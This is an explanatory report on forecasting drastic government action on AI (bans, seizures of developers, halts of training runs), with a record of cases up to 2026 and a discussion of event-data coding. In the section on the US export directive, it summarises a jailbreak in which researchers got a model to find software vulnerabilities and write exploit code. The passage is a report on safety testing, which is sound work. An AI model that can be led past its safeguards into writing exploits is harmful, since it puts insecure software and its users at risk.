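# Forecasting whether at least one government will take drastic action on AI

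## What exactly is being forecast?

Drastic action on artificial intelligence (AI) is a binding government act that bans or blocks an AI system, takes control of a company that develops AI, or orders a halt to a model or training run. A model is the trained program behind a service such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, and a training run is the long computation that produces it. Forecasters can borrow methods from political forecasting, where researchers have long estimated the yearly chance of coups, wars and mass killings country by country.

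The at-least-one probability is the chance that one or more governments in a stated set take a stated action within a stated period. It can be much higher than the chance that a particular country acts. Suppose that each of the 193 members of the United Nations (UN) had a 1% chance of blocking a chatbot nationwide during 2027, and that each decided independently. The chance of at least one block would then be about 86%, because all 193 would have to hold back for there to be none. The 86% matters to a firm that sells everywhere, but a firm whose customers all live in Norway needs only Norway's 1%. Real governments read the same news and watch each other, so the chance of at least one block can be well below 86% even if every country's 1% is right.

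### Three kinds of act and their edges

A ban or block stops a population from using an AI system. If a ministry forbids its staff to open a chatbot on their work laptops, it is acting as an employer, and everyone else in the country can still use the chatbot. An order from the telecoms regulator for every internet provider to cut off the site would be a nationwide block. Headlines use "block" for both. Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here's why* (2026) concerned a rule that applied only to government employees, who lost the browser versions of both chatbots on 26 October 2026.

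Rules that drive a product off the market are harder to classify. A Chinese rule of July 2026 led ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI-companion apps, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight*. The rule is a ban if it forbids such apps, and ordinary product regulation with a drastic effect if it sets conditions that the companies could have met but found too costly. Because the definition depends on what the government did rather than on the effect, a coder has to read the rule to classify it.

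Seizure means that the state takes control of a developer, regardless of how many shares it owns. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an essay from June 2026, puts formal seizure at the outer edge of a continuum of state controls that also includes licences for computing power and priority access to models. A government would seize an AI company if it decreed that no model could be released without its commissioner's approval, even if it owned no shares. Buying 10% of the company on the stock exchange, with an ordinary shareholder's vote, would only be an investment.

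In 2025 the Netherlands took control of a company without owning it, though the company, Nexperia, makes chips and does not develop AI. An emergency supply law gave the economics minister the power to block or reverse company decisions while production continued, as the Dutch government explained in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025). A similar order against an AI developer would probably count as seizure. It is less clear whether ownership without formal control would count. R Street, a think tank opposed to state stakes in technology companies, argues in *The Siren Song of the Golden Share* that even a minority stake works as control once politicians can put pressure on business decisions. Wu (2026), in *Scaling Sovereign Wealth*, describes a US Senate bill that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" AI company to pay Americans an annual dividend.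 Whether that would be a takeover depends on the votes and board seats that come with the shares.

An emergency halt stops a model or a training run itself, whereas a block only cuts off users in one territory. If a minister phones a developer to voice alarm and the developer pauses its training run for a month, that is a voluntary delay. If the minister instead signs an order that makes it illegal to continue the run, that is a halt. Much of current American practice falls between these two cases. The Cairo Review describes a June 2026 executive order that rejects licensing and offers developers a voluntary 30-day pathway for giving the government early access to new models, but AI executives reportedly believe that officials expect them to take part.

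A law can also sound weaker than it is. *Article 93* of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, lets the European Commission "request" that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. A company that ignores the request risks a fine, so the request is binding in practice. The same article lets the Commission issue a decision that makes a company's voluntary commitments binding.

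### Five choices that fix the question

Forecasting platforms have had to learn to write questions that don't lead to disputes. Metaculus, one of the largest, asks writers to define every term, anticipate edge cases and give explicit dates. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* also include a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which asks whether a clairvoyant who could see the future would be able to give a definite answer. "Will governments crack down on AI?" fails this test. A question about drastic AI action can pass only if it specifies the act, the set of governments, the period, the evidence that counts, and how to treat partial or reversed acts.

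The forecast question should specify a minimum for what kind of AI system counts, as well as whether the government action is a ban, seizure or halt. National authorities in the European Union (EU) can restrict, prohibit, recall or withdraw a high-risk AI system whose maker has not corrected faulty paperwork, as the European Commission's *Article 83* sets out. The AI Act's high-risk uses include screening job applicants. If withdrawing one obscure hiring tool counted as a ban, the probability of at least one ban among EU members over a few years could approach certainty, making the forecast uninformative. A minimum such as "a general-purpose chatbot open to the public" avoids this problem.

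The question also needs to specify which governments count. The 193 UN members are the natural starting point, but the EU is not one of them, and the Commission can act separately from the 27 member states. US states can already limit the users, functions and locations of AI services, as Scribner (2026) reported in *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*. Including the states would add fifty governments that could act. The question could also reasonably include or exclude court orders, which are as binding as a minister's.

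The forecast needs a start date, an end date, and a rule for dating the government's action. A parliament might pass a ban in December 2027 that takes effect in March 2028. Whether a forecast for 2027 is correct would then depend on which date counts.

Even well-written questions can go wrong in what they accept as evidence. Metaculus' *Question Approval Checklist* asks writers to check whether they are forecasting the event or only what their named source will report. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* gives the example of a North Korean missile launch that happened but resolved as "no" because the US Department of Defense never issued the confirmation that the rules required. Relying on news reports alone is also risky. When the Dutch government suspended its Nexperia order, Calatayud and Kirby (2025) had to correct the first version of *Netherlands Hands Back Control of Chip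 Maker Nexperia to Chinese Owner*, which implied a return of full control even though a separate court order suspending the chief executive still stood. A government that stops a training run on national-security grounds may also keep the order secret, so a question that relies on public evidence covers only halts that become known.

The Nexperia order also shows why a forecasting question needs to specify how reversals are treated. The minister invoked the law on 30 September 2025 and suspended the order about seven weeks later, after meetings with the Chinese authorities that the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) called constructive. A case like this would resolve "yes" if an act counts once the government issues it, but "no" if the order must still be in force on 31 December. The question also needs to specify in advance whether partial acts count, such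 as a block in one province or for users under 18.

A version precise enough for someone who knew the future to answer might be: "Between 1 January and 31 December 2027, will the national government of at least one UN member order internet providers to block public access to a general-purpose chatbot across its whole territory, with the block in force for at least seven days, as shown by an official text or, failing that, by reports from two international news agencies?" Changing almost any phrase in this question would change the probability.

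### Which governments could act

Almost any government can block a service by giving orders to its own internet providers. A government can seize a developer only if one is within its reach, and it can halt a training run only if either the developer or the computers are within its reach.

That shrinks the set a great deal. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* counts notable AI models by country for 2025: 50 from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and 1 each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Hong Kong has no UN seat, so these seven places represent six UN members. The count is a curated selection and credits a model to any country where one of its authors works, so it gives only a rough idea of which countries host a developer worth seizing. Computing power is even more concentrated, with the United States and China accounting for nearly all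 the estimated training compute of frontier (most advanced) models in the database that Poleg charts in *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

The threshold affects which borderline countries count, and a lower one would include more of them. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation, had identified 33 AI models that probably took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. Most came from American and Chinese companies, but the list also included models from Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia.

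If only five governments could order a frontier training run halted, and each had an independent 1% chance of doing so in 2027, the probability that at least one would do so would be about 5%. If each of the 193 governments that could block a chatbot had the same independent 1% chance of blocking one, the probability would be about 86%. A forecaster who used the probability for one group to forecast the other's actions would be badly wrong.

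### The forecaster's vocabulary

A country-year is one country observed for one year, so 193 countries over three years make 579 country-years. A base rate is how often an event has happened per unit of time or per country-year. Four blocks in those 579 country-years would give a base rate of about 0.7% per country-year.

The base rate per government depends on which governments are counted. One emergency halt in three years is a yearly rate of 1 in 579 per government if all 193 UN members could order one, and 1 in 15 if only five could. If only five could, the first rate is too low for each of them by a factor of almost forty. The yearly probability that at least one government orders a halt hardly changes, because the lower rate applies to more countries. If governments act independently, it is 28% with 193 governments and 29% with five. The choice matters more when the number of governments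 able to order a halt grows, or when someone uses the rate to forecast a single country.

Hazard is the chance that an event happens in the next short period, given that it has not happened yet. If 100 countries start January without a block and two impose one that month, the January hazard is 2%. In February, 98 countries are at risk of a first block. A steady hazard of 1% a month adds up to a chance of about 11% over a year.

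Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, out of 50 events given a 10% chance, about five should happen. Discrimination is the ability to rank likelier cases above less likely ones. A common measure of discrimination pairs every country that acted with every country that did not, then calculates the share of pairs in which the forecaster gave the higher probability to the one that acted, counting ties as half. Three pairs out of four gives 0.75, and guessing gives 0.5. Statisticians call this number the area under the ROC curve, which plots hits against false alarms. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, point out that the curve shows discrimination but not calibration.

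The Brier score combines the two. It is the average of (x − y)² over all forecasts, where x is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does. Dimitriadis and colleagues explain that forecasters get the best expected score by stating what they believe. *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives the standard decomposition of the average score, which is a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating likely from unlikely cases, plus a term that depends only on the base rate.

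### Ranking countries and adding them up

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination, or vice versa. A forecaster who gives every country the same probability, equal to the true average, is perfectly calibrated but may have no ability to tell events from non-events, as *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes. *Skill of data based predictions versus dynamical models* (2013), a study of temperature forecasts, observes that halving every probability leaves the ROC curve, a measure of discrimination, unchanged but usually worsens the Brier score.

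The halving would do no harm for some purposes. The Early Warning Project at the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum ranks more than 160 countries each year by their risk of a new mass killing and treats the top 30 as high risk, according to its *About the Statistical Risk Assessment*. The project's *Statistical Risk Assessment 2025–26* defines a mass killing as armed groups deliberately killing at least 1,000 noncombatant civilians of a targeted group in one country within 12 months. The Wire's *India Among Top Countries at Risk of Mass Atrocities* reports that India ranked fourth of 168 countries, with an estimated 7.5% chance of such a killing before the end of 2026. The project uses its model to help choose countries for closer study, according to its *Countries at Risk for Intrastate Mass Killing 2024–25*. That purpose requires only discrimination, the ability to rank countries by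 risk. If every probability on the list were twice as high as it should be, India would still be fourth and the researchers would study the same countries.

An at-least-one forecast cannot. In the invented example below, 2 of 100 countries block a chatbot during a year. Two of the three forecasters had singled out the same ten countries beforehand, including both that blocked it. The last column is calculated as if the countries were independent.

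| Forecaster | Probability of a block in the year | Discrimination | Brier score | At-least-one probability, 100 countries, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% for all 100 | 0.50 | 0.0196 | 87% |
| Ben | 20% for ten, 0% for ninety | 0.96 | 0.0160 | 89% |
| Carla | 10% for ten, 0% for ninety | 0.96 | 0.0170 | 65% |

Ana cannot tell one country from another, but her at-least-one probability is close to Ben's because both expect two blocks in total. Carla ranks the countries exactly as Ben does and would make the same watch list, but she expects only one block, so her at-least-one probability is lower, at 65%. Her Brier score is still only 0.001 worse than Ben's and better than Ana's. A forecaster can therefore score well on individual countries while being far off on the at-least-one probability.

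Errors of this kind also take a long time to detect when the probabilities are small. If each of the 193 UN members had an independent 0.5% chance of blocking a chatbot in 2027, instead of 1%, the probability of at least one block that year would be 62% rather than 86%. A year with no block would be unsurprising at 0.5%, where it has a 38% chance, and would still happen 14% of the time at 1%.

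## Which governments have already taken drastic action on AI?

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, at least five national governments have blocked an AI system for all or a large part of the public: Italy, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines and the United States. Most of the blocks ended within a month, after the company changed something or made promises about how it would run the service. There is no public sign that any government has taken over an AI developer or ordered a training run stopped.

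### Italy's data-protection orders

Italy acted against ChatGPT four months after its release. On 30 March 2023, the president of the Garante, the national data protection authority, used an urgent procedure to forbid OpenAI from processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order was based on Article 58(2)(f) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. A chatbot can hardly serve people without processing their data, and OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy, according to IRIS Merlin, a European legal database.

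OpenAI offered to talk on 3 April and met the Garante's board by video two days later. In its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), the Garante set nine conditions and offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met the first seven by 30 April. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data for training, give people a way to object, and ask Italian users their age. ChatGPT was available again on 28 April, as Fortune (2023) reported, 29 days after the order.

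This was effectively a ban, but a strictly worded question could easily exclude it. The Garante is an independent authority, not a ministry, and it gave its order to OpenAI, not to internet providers. A question on whether a national government would order internet providers to block a chatbot would therefore have resolved "no".

The Garante moved faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. It asked the two companies behind the service for information on 28 January 2025. They replied the next day that they had never entered the Italian market, had removed their app from Italian app stores, and were not subject to EU privacy law. The Garante found that the website still worked for registered users in Italy, and on 30 January it issued an order. The order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), cites several breaches, including storing users' data in China without the required safeguards.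 It also made the limitation "definitive", whereas ChatGPT's had been provisional.

Formally, the DeepSeek order is the longest-lasting ban of a major chatbot in the record. *Italy* (2025), an entry in Global Trade Alert's database of trade measures, lists it as in force with no revocation date. But DeepSeek only partly obeyed it. Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that people who had already downloaded the app could still use it and that the website stayed available. Global Trade Alert also describes the measure as a block on app stores, although, according to the Garante, the app was already gone from them when it issued the order. A question about whether Italy banned DeepSeek would resolve "yes", even though one about whether Italians lost access to it would probably resolve "no".

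The Garante had also blocked Replika, a companion chatbot, in February 2023, citing risks to minors. Replika is not a general-purpose chatbot, so whether the block counts as drastic action depends on the minimum the question sets.

### The American directive of June 2026

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations, which could use it to find and fix weaknesses in software. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department.

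According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required a licence before any export or transfer of either model and treated access by a foreign national as an export. The requirement covered foreigners everywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, but not American users. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all users worldwide.

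On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a second letter, which let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Commerce lifted all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that Anthropic promised in return to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models.

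#### The dispute over the law

Commerce cited two legal grounds. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation that lets the department require a licence when an item might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

Mayer Brown found both uses novel. Commerce had apparently never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it had said that using cloud software remotely is not an export. The military-intelligence rule concerns particular countries, while the letter covered every foreign person.

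In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, written before the legal grounds became public, Rozenshtein (2026) was somewhat more generous and called the legal framework at least plausible on its face. He thought export law best fitted a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up. Ordinary users never receive the weights, though, so a control on weights alone would not have affected them. He also pointed out that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

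A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Commerce lifted it before a court decided the case. That leaves the power untested, and a future commerce secretary could send a similar letter to another developer.

The public might also never have heard of the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) explains that Commerce sends such letters to chip companies fairly regularly and does not publish them. Anthropic announced this order itself, and a US official then confirmed it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

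#### The dispute over the reasons

Commerce acted after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. According to the risk-intelligence company RANE (2026), the White House was worried about China's access to the model. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, gave the government's side, which Rozenshtein summarises. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export controls as a last resort when Anthropic refused. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

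In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases of frontier models. Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

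Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) provides the most specific evidence. Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the government's letter contained no technical details to weigh against it. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but rejects harmless coding requests more often.

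Some observers suspected that the order came from a grudge against Anthropic. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The motive matters a lot for forecasting. If Commerce was reacting to the model's abilities, each more capable model could prompt another order, but if it was mostly punishing Anthropic, the episode is weak evidence about what would happen to Google or OpenAI.

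#### A ban or a halt?

The directive's text banned access by foreign nationals, who are about 96% of the world's population. Its effect was close to an emergency halt, because nobody could use either model. But Americans could lawfully have kept using both, and the directive did not stop Anthropic from training models. It counts as a ban here because the classification is based on what the government ordered. A forecaster who cares about service outages would reasonably call it a halt, so anyone writing a question about halts needs to specify whether the order's text or its effect decides.

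### Pressure without a binding ban

On the day Commerce partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of approved customers. It did so after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). Mayer Brown quotes OpenAI as calling the limit a "short-term step" towards a broader release within weeks.

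The government's request to OpenAI was not binding, so it was neither a ban nor a halt. But OpenAI was under some pressure to comply, since two weeks earlier, if Sacks is right, Anthropic had turned down a request and then received an order. OpenAI's compliance also fits the view that officials were worried about capabilities in general, not only about Anthropic. If developers learn from this to comply with such requests, the government could issue fewer binding orders while gaining more actual control over releases.

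The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over contract terms. Anthropic won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 but prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Hegseth demanded that the company accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026, and it refused. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth labelled the company a supply-chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which cites the court's opinion. Anthropic called the label "an unprecedented action" against an American company, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026).

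There were in fact two designations under two procurement laws, and they fared differently in court:

- A federal judge in San Francisco suspended the first designation and the president's order on 26 March, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation*. In August she ruled that designation unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights, as Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported.
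- An appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one on 25 September. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) describes what it restricts: the military's own use of Claude, and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work.

None of this is drastic AI action as defined here, because the Pentagon was choosing only what to buy and what its suppliers could use in their work for it. The rest of the country kept access to Claude. The Pentagon's restriction reaches further than Sweden's rule for government employees because it applies to contractors, which are private companies, but MeriTalk noted in April that they could still use Claude in their other work.

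China's rule on companion apps, in force since 15 July 2026, is harder to classify. The Next Web's *China switched off millions of AI companions overnight. Users are grieving* (2026) describes most of it as conditions on services, such as not emotionally manipulating users into poor decisions and warning them against relying on the service too much. One clause also prohibits services from having "replacing social interaction" as a goal, which comes close to outlawing the product. But ByteDance is steering its users to another app with AI characters, so some version of the product seems to be legal. On balance, the rule looks like strict product regulation, though millions of users experienced it as a ban.

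On 28 September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, Scribner reported. If the court grants it, this could be the first public order to stop the development of a frontier model, and it would come from a US state. The request is not binding, and neither are the investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI that the European Commission is reportedly planning.

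### Has any government seized a developer?

No known case meets the definition. The United States came closest in February 2026, when it threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs. Lawfare reported that the administration apparently dropped the threat in favour of the supply-chain label. Carrying out the threat might not have met the definition either, because forcing a company to supply its product on the government's terms is not necessarily the same as taking control of the company.

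The Dutch intervention at the chipmaker Nexperia is close enough to drastic action on AI to be a useful comparison for some purposes. It showed that a wealthy democracy will take control of a technology company's decisions at short notice. Like most of the AI bans, it was short-lived.

But the Nexperia takeover is weak evidence of how often governments seize AI developers. The minister was protecting the supply of a physical product, and a law about the availability of goods probably would not cover an AI model. A forecaster who counts Nexperia because it looks similar should also count all the other strategic technology companies that governments could have seized that year but didn't, which would make the base rate very low. It is better to leave Nexperia out of the count and use it as evidence that seizure is legally and politically possible.

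### The record to December 2026

The table lists the main actions and near cases. Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, after users generated sexualised images of real people with it.

| Date | Actor | Target | Act | Legal instrument | Duration and reversal | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2023 | Italy | Replika | Stopped processing of Italian users' data | Data-protection order | Provisional order | Ban |
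| 30 Mar 2023 | Italy | ChatGPT | Stopped processing of data of people in Italy | Privacy regulation, Art. 58(2)(f) | 29 days; service returned after OpenAI met conditions | Ban |
| 30 Jan 2025 | Italy | DeepSeek | Same, but "definitive" | Privacy regulation, Art. 58(2)(f) | No revocation date; partly ignored | Ban |
| 30 Sep 2025 | Netherlands | Nexperia (chips) | Took power to block or reverse company decisions | Goods Availability Act | About seven weeks; suspended after talks with China | Takeover, but not of an AI developer |
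| Jan 2026 | Indonesia | Grok | Blocked access | Communications ministry's order | About three weeks; lifted on conditions | Ban |
| Jan 2026 | Malaysia | Grok | Blocked access | Communications regulator's order | About two weeks; lifted | Ban |
| Jan 2026 | Philippines | Grok | Blocked access | Telecoms authorities' order | About a week; lifted | Ban |
| Feb–Mar 2026 | US Pentagon | Anthropic | Excluded Claude from Pentagon work | Two procurement laws | One designation struck down, the other upheld | None (procurement) |
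| 12 Jun 2026 | US Commerce Department | Fable 5, Mythos 5 | Required a licence for foreign access | Export-control letter | 18 days; partly lifted after 14 | Ban, with the effect of a halt |
| 26 Jun 2026 | US government | GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the release | None | OpenAI expected weeks | None (request) |
| 15 Jul 2026 | China | Companion apps | Restricted design and purpose | National regulation | No reversal reported | Regulation (borderline) |
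| 26 Oct 2026 | Sweden | ChatGPT, Claude | Blocked browser versions for government staff | Workplace rule | No reversal reported | None (employer) |

In total, five governments issued seven bans in four years. That is a base rate of about 0.9% per country-year across the 193 UN members, but the bans are clustered. Italy issued three of them. Three others concerned Grok and came within days of each other, so they count as one episode, meaning a group of actions that share a trigger or copy each other. That leaves five episodes, or a little more than one a year, and four if the question covers only general-purpose chatbots.

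These figures are minimums because they leave out secret orders and probably some blocks that got little international coverage. They also leave out standing censorship. China blocks ChatGPT with its national internet filter, for example, but there is no dated order to put in the table. The absence of any ban in 2024 may therefore reflect gaps in reporting as much as what governments did.

The five bans that ended were short. The ban on ChatGPT lasted 29 days, the American ban 18 days, and the Grok blocks between about one and three weeks. None of them would have counted if the question had required a ban to still be in force on 31 December.

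## Can event data count these actions reliably?

Existing event databases can't reliably count drastic AI action. They record who did what to whom and when, and political scientists use them to count protests, threats and attacks. People or machines code the records from news or official documents. The databases have no category for drastic AI action, and such actions are so rare that even an accurate machine would produce more false records than true ones. Machines can still find candidates for a person to check, and a hand-checked list is feasible because there have been only seven known bans in four years.

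### From a news sentence to a record

The political scientist Philip Schrodt uses a report from Baghdad to show how an early coding program called TABARI works. In the report, Iraqi leaders criticise Turkey for bombing Kurdish militants in northern Iraq. TABARI makes two records. The first has the Iraqi government as the source, Turkey as the target and criticism (number 111) as the action. The second has Turkey as the source, Kurdish rebels in Iraq as the target and the bombing (number 223) as the action. A full record also has a date.

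The program finds the action by looking up phrases in a dictionary. For years the standard coding scheme was CAMEO (Conflict and Mediation Event Observations). *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (2016) explains that CAMEO sorts more than 200 kinds of action under 20 headings, such as "Protest", and lists the verb phrases that signal each kind. Matching phrases is a poor way to find AI bans, because headlines use "block" for both workplace rules and nationwide bans.

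A newer scheme, PLOVER, has only 18 broad types of action but separates words from deeds more carefully. *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough* (He, Brandt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hunger strike, which PLOVER codes as THREATEN when it is announced, PROTEST when it is carried out and YIELD when it ends. A count of AI bans must also distinguish between threatening, issuing and lifting an order. But PLOVER has no type for banning a product, so the American directive of June 2026 would probably be coded as SANCTION or COERCE, which also cover many actions unrelated to AI.

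### The main databases

Of the three best-known machine-coded databases, only GDELT (the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone) is still running. ICEWS, which began as a US military project to give early warning of crises, ended on 11 April 2023, according to a note on Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source software. Its successor, POLECAT, used PLOVER and drew on more than a thousand news sources in seven languages but stopped receiving updates in 2024, as Dell'Orto and Kommandeur (2026) report in *GENOME*. Neither ICEWS nor POLECAT covers 2025 or 2026, when five of the seven known bans happened.

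GDELT, which uses CAMEO, adds about 63 million event records a year. *Research on the Development and Application of the GDELT Event Database* (Hong, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,200 records from 2021 with the original articles. Only about 55% had the participants and event type right, even though incomplete entries counted as correct. *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records* (Klimin, 2026) cites an older audit in which only 21% of GDELT records with working links matched the kind of event the auditors were looking for.

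Dell'Orto and Kommandeur built the GENOME dataset to fill the gap that POLECAT left. A language model reads newswire articles and dates each event by when it happened, not when the article appeared. The public files in HCSS Data Lab's *GENOME* repository cover only February to June 2024, a period with no known ban. The model extracts a single core event from nearly every article, so a story about Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocking Grok would normally produce one record instead of three.

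### Language models as coders

He and colleagues tested four small open language models on PLOVER coding. Each model was given a news text with the two parties marked and had to choose the action. Answers were scored by macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. It combines the share of the model's answers in each category that are right with the share of true cases the model finds, then averages across categories. The models averaged 0.457 when given only the category names, and 0.633 when also given definitions, examples and rules for difficult cases. An older system built specially for the task scored 0.824.

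Reversing the order of the definitions changed 21% of the models' answers but barely affected their overall accuracy. Such changes might cancel out in a dataset of thousands of protests, but one or two would noticeably alter a base rate calculated from only seven bans. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the leading models of 2026 would probably do better.

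Ma, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *MDAF*, got much better results by splitting the work into two steps. They coded passages about China from government websites in five English-speaking countries and checked 356 of them against human coders. When a language model answered every question at once, it correctly judged how far a policy had got, from intention to completed action, 61% of the time. Accuracy rose to 93% when the model first reasoned in ordinary language and a separate step turned that reasoning into a label. The same change raised accuracy from 65% to 93% in identifying the level of government or other body that acted. A coder needs both answers to tell Italy's order against ChatGPT, which a national authority issued, from the Florida attorney general's request to a court.

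Both studies tested the models on passages that people had already selected as relevant, whereas almost every article in the daily news is irrelevant.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a machine classifies 100,000 articles, 20 of which each report a different drastic AI action. It flags all 20, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, or about 100 articles. About five in six of its flags are therefore wrong, even though it classifies 99.9% of the articles correctly.

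In general, the share of flags that are right is

true events caught ÷ (true events caught + irrelevant articles × false-alarm rate).

If the machine caught only 16 of the 20 events, about 14% of its flags would be right. For half its flags to be right while it caught all 20, it would need a false-alarm rate of 0.02%. Real news streams are far bigger than 100,000 articles. *Comparison of Common Crawl News & GDELT* (El Ouadi and Beskow, 2026) counted 96 million articles in GDELT for the first half of 2023. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce about 96,000 false flags in those six months.

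Classifying articles more accurately would reduce the number of false alarms. In *The AI-GPR Index*, Iacoviello and Tong (2026) used a language model to score about 5 million newspaper articles for geopolitical risk, which produced fewer false alarms than keyword matching. A forecaster could also discard every article that doesn't mention both AI and a government. This would remove most of the irrelevant articles, but the remaining ones would be the hardest to judge, such as stories about a ban that a minister has only proposed or one that applies only to civil servants. The false-alarm rate among them would probably be much higher than 0.1%.

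People can remove false alarms with little work when there are few of them. Checking 120 flags at five minutes each takes ten hours. It therefore makes sense to set the machine to flag too many events rather than too few, because a checker can reject false alarms but won't see events the machine didn't flag.

### Hand-curated policy records

Databases of government measures avoid much of this because their entries start from a policy change. The entry on the June 2026 directive in Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access* shows how much they can record:

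| Field | Entry | What a forecaster should know |
|---|---|---|
| Policy area | International trade | A search limited to consumer protection or online content would miss it |
| Policy instrument | Export ban | The letter formally required a licence |
| Regulated activity | ML (machine learning) and AI development | Anthropic could still develop and train models |
| Implementation level | National | Separates it from action by a US state |
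| Government branch | Executive | Separates it from a court order or a law |
| Government body | Central government | Leaves out the Commerce Department |
| Timeline | In force 12 June, revoked 30 June | Gives the 18-day duration but omits the partial reopening on 26 June |
| Source | Anthropic's statement, marked "Non-official" | The government did not publish the letter |

The timeline is the main advantage over machine-coded event data, which would usually list the start and end of a ban as two unconnected records. But a forecaster who took the "regulated activity" field literally could mistake this ban for a halt to development.

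The Global Trade Alert database covers trade measures, so it would probably miss a halt that a government imposed on a domestic developer. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs an AI incident monitor that tracks harm rather than government action. The OECD's *Global ChatGPT Outage Disrupts Service Worldwide* (2026) classifies a technical failure with just over 250 complaints as an "AI incident". A government ban, however, could easily be classified as "complementary information", the monitor's label for responses to AI risks.

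That monitor also shows that automated sorting can be unreliable. The OECD's *US Considers Export Controls on Advanced AI Models to Prevent Misuse* gathers dozens of articles from May 2024 about controls that the US government was only considering. Some of these near-identical stories are labeled "AI hazard" and others "complementary information". The group also includes an article about online court services in Chengdu and several about Sam Altman's views on the economy.

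### Duplicates, gaps and false trends

Hong and colleagues found that as many as 20% of GDELT's records were duplicates, which they defined as records less than 24 hours apart with the same participants, type and place. This rule would miss duplicates in a long-running story like the American directive. An article on 29 June that recalled the original order could produce a second "ban" more than two weeks after the first. Dating events by when they happened would fix that, if the software got the date right.

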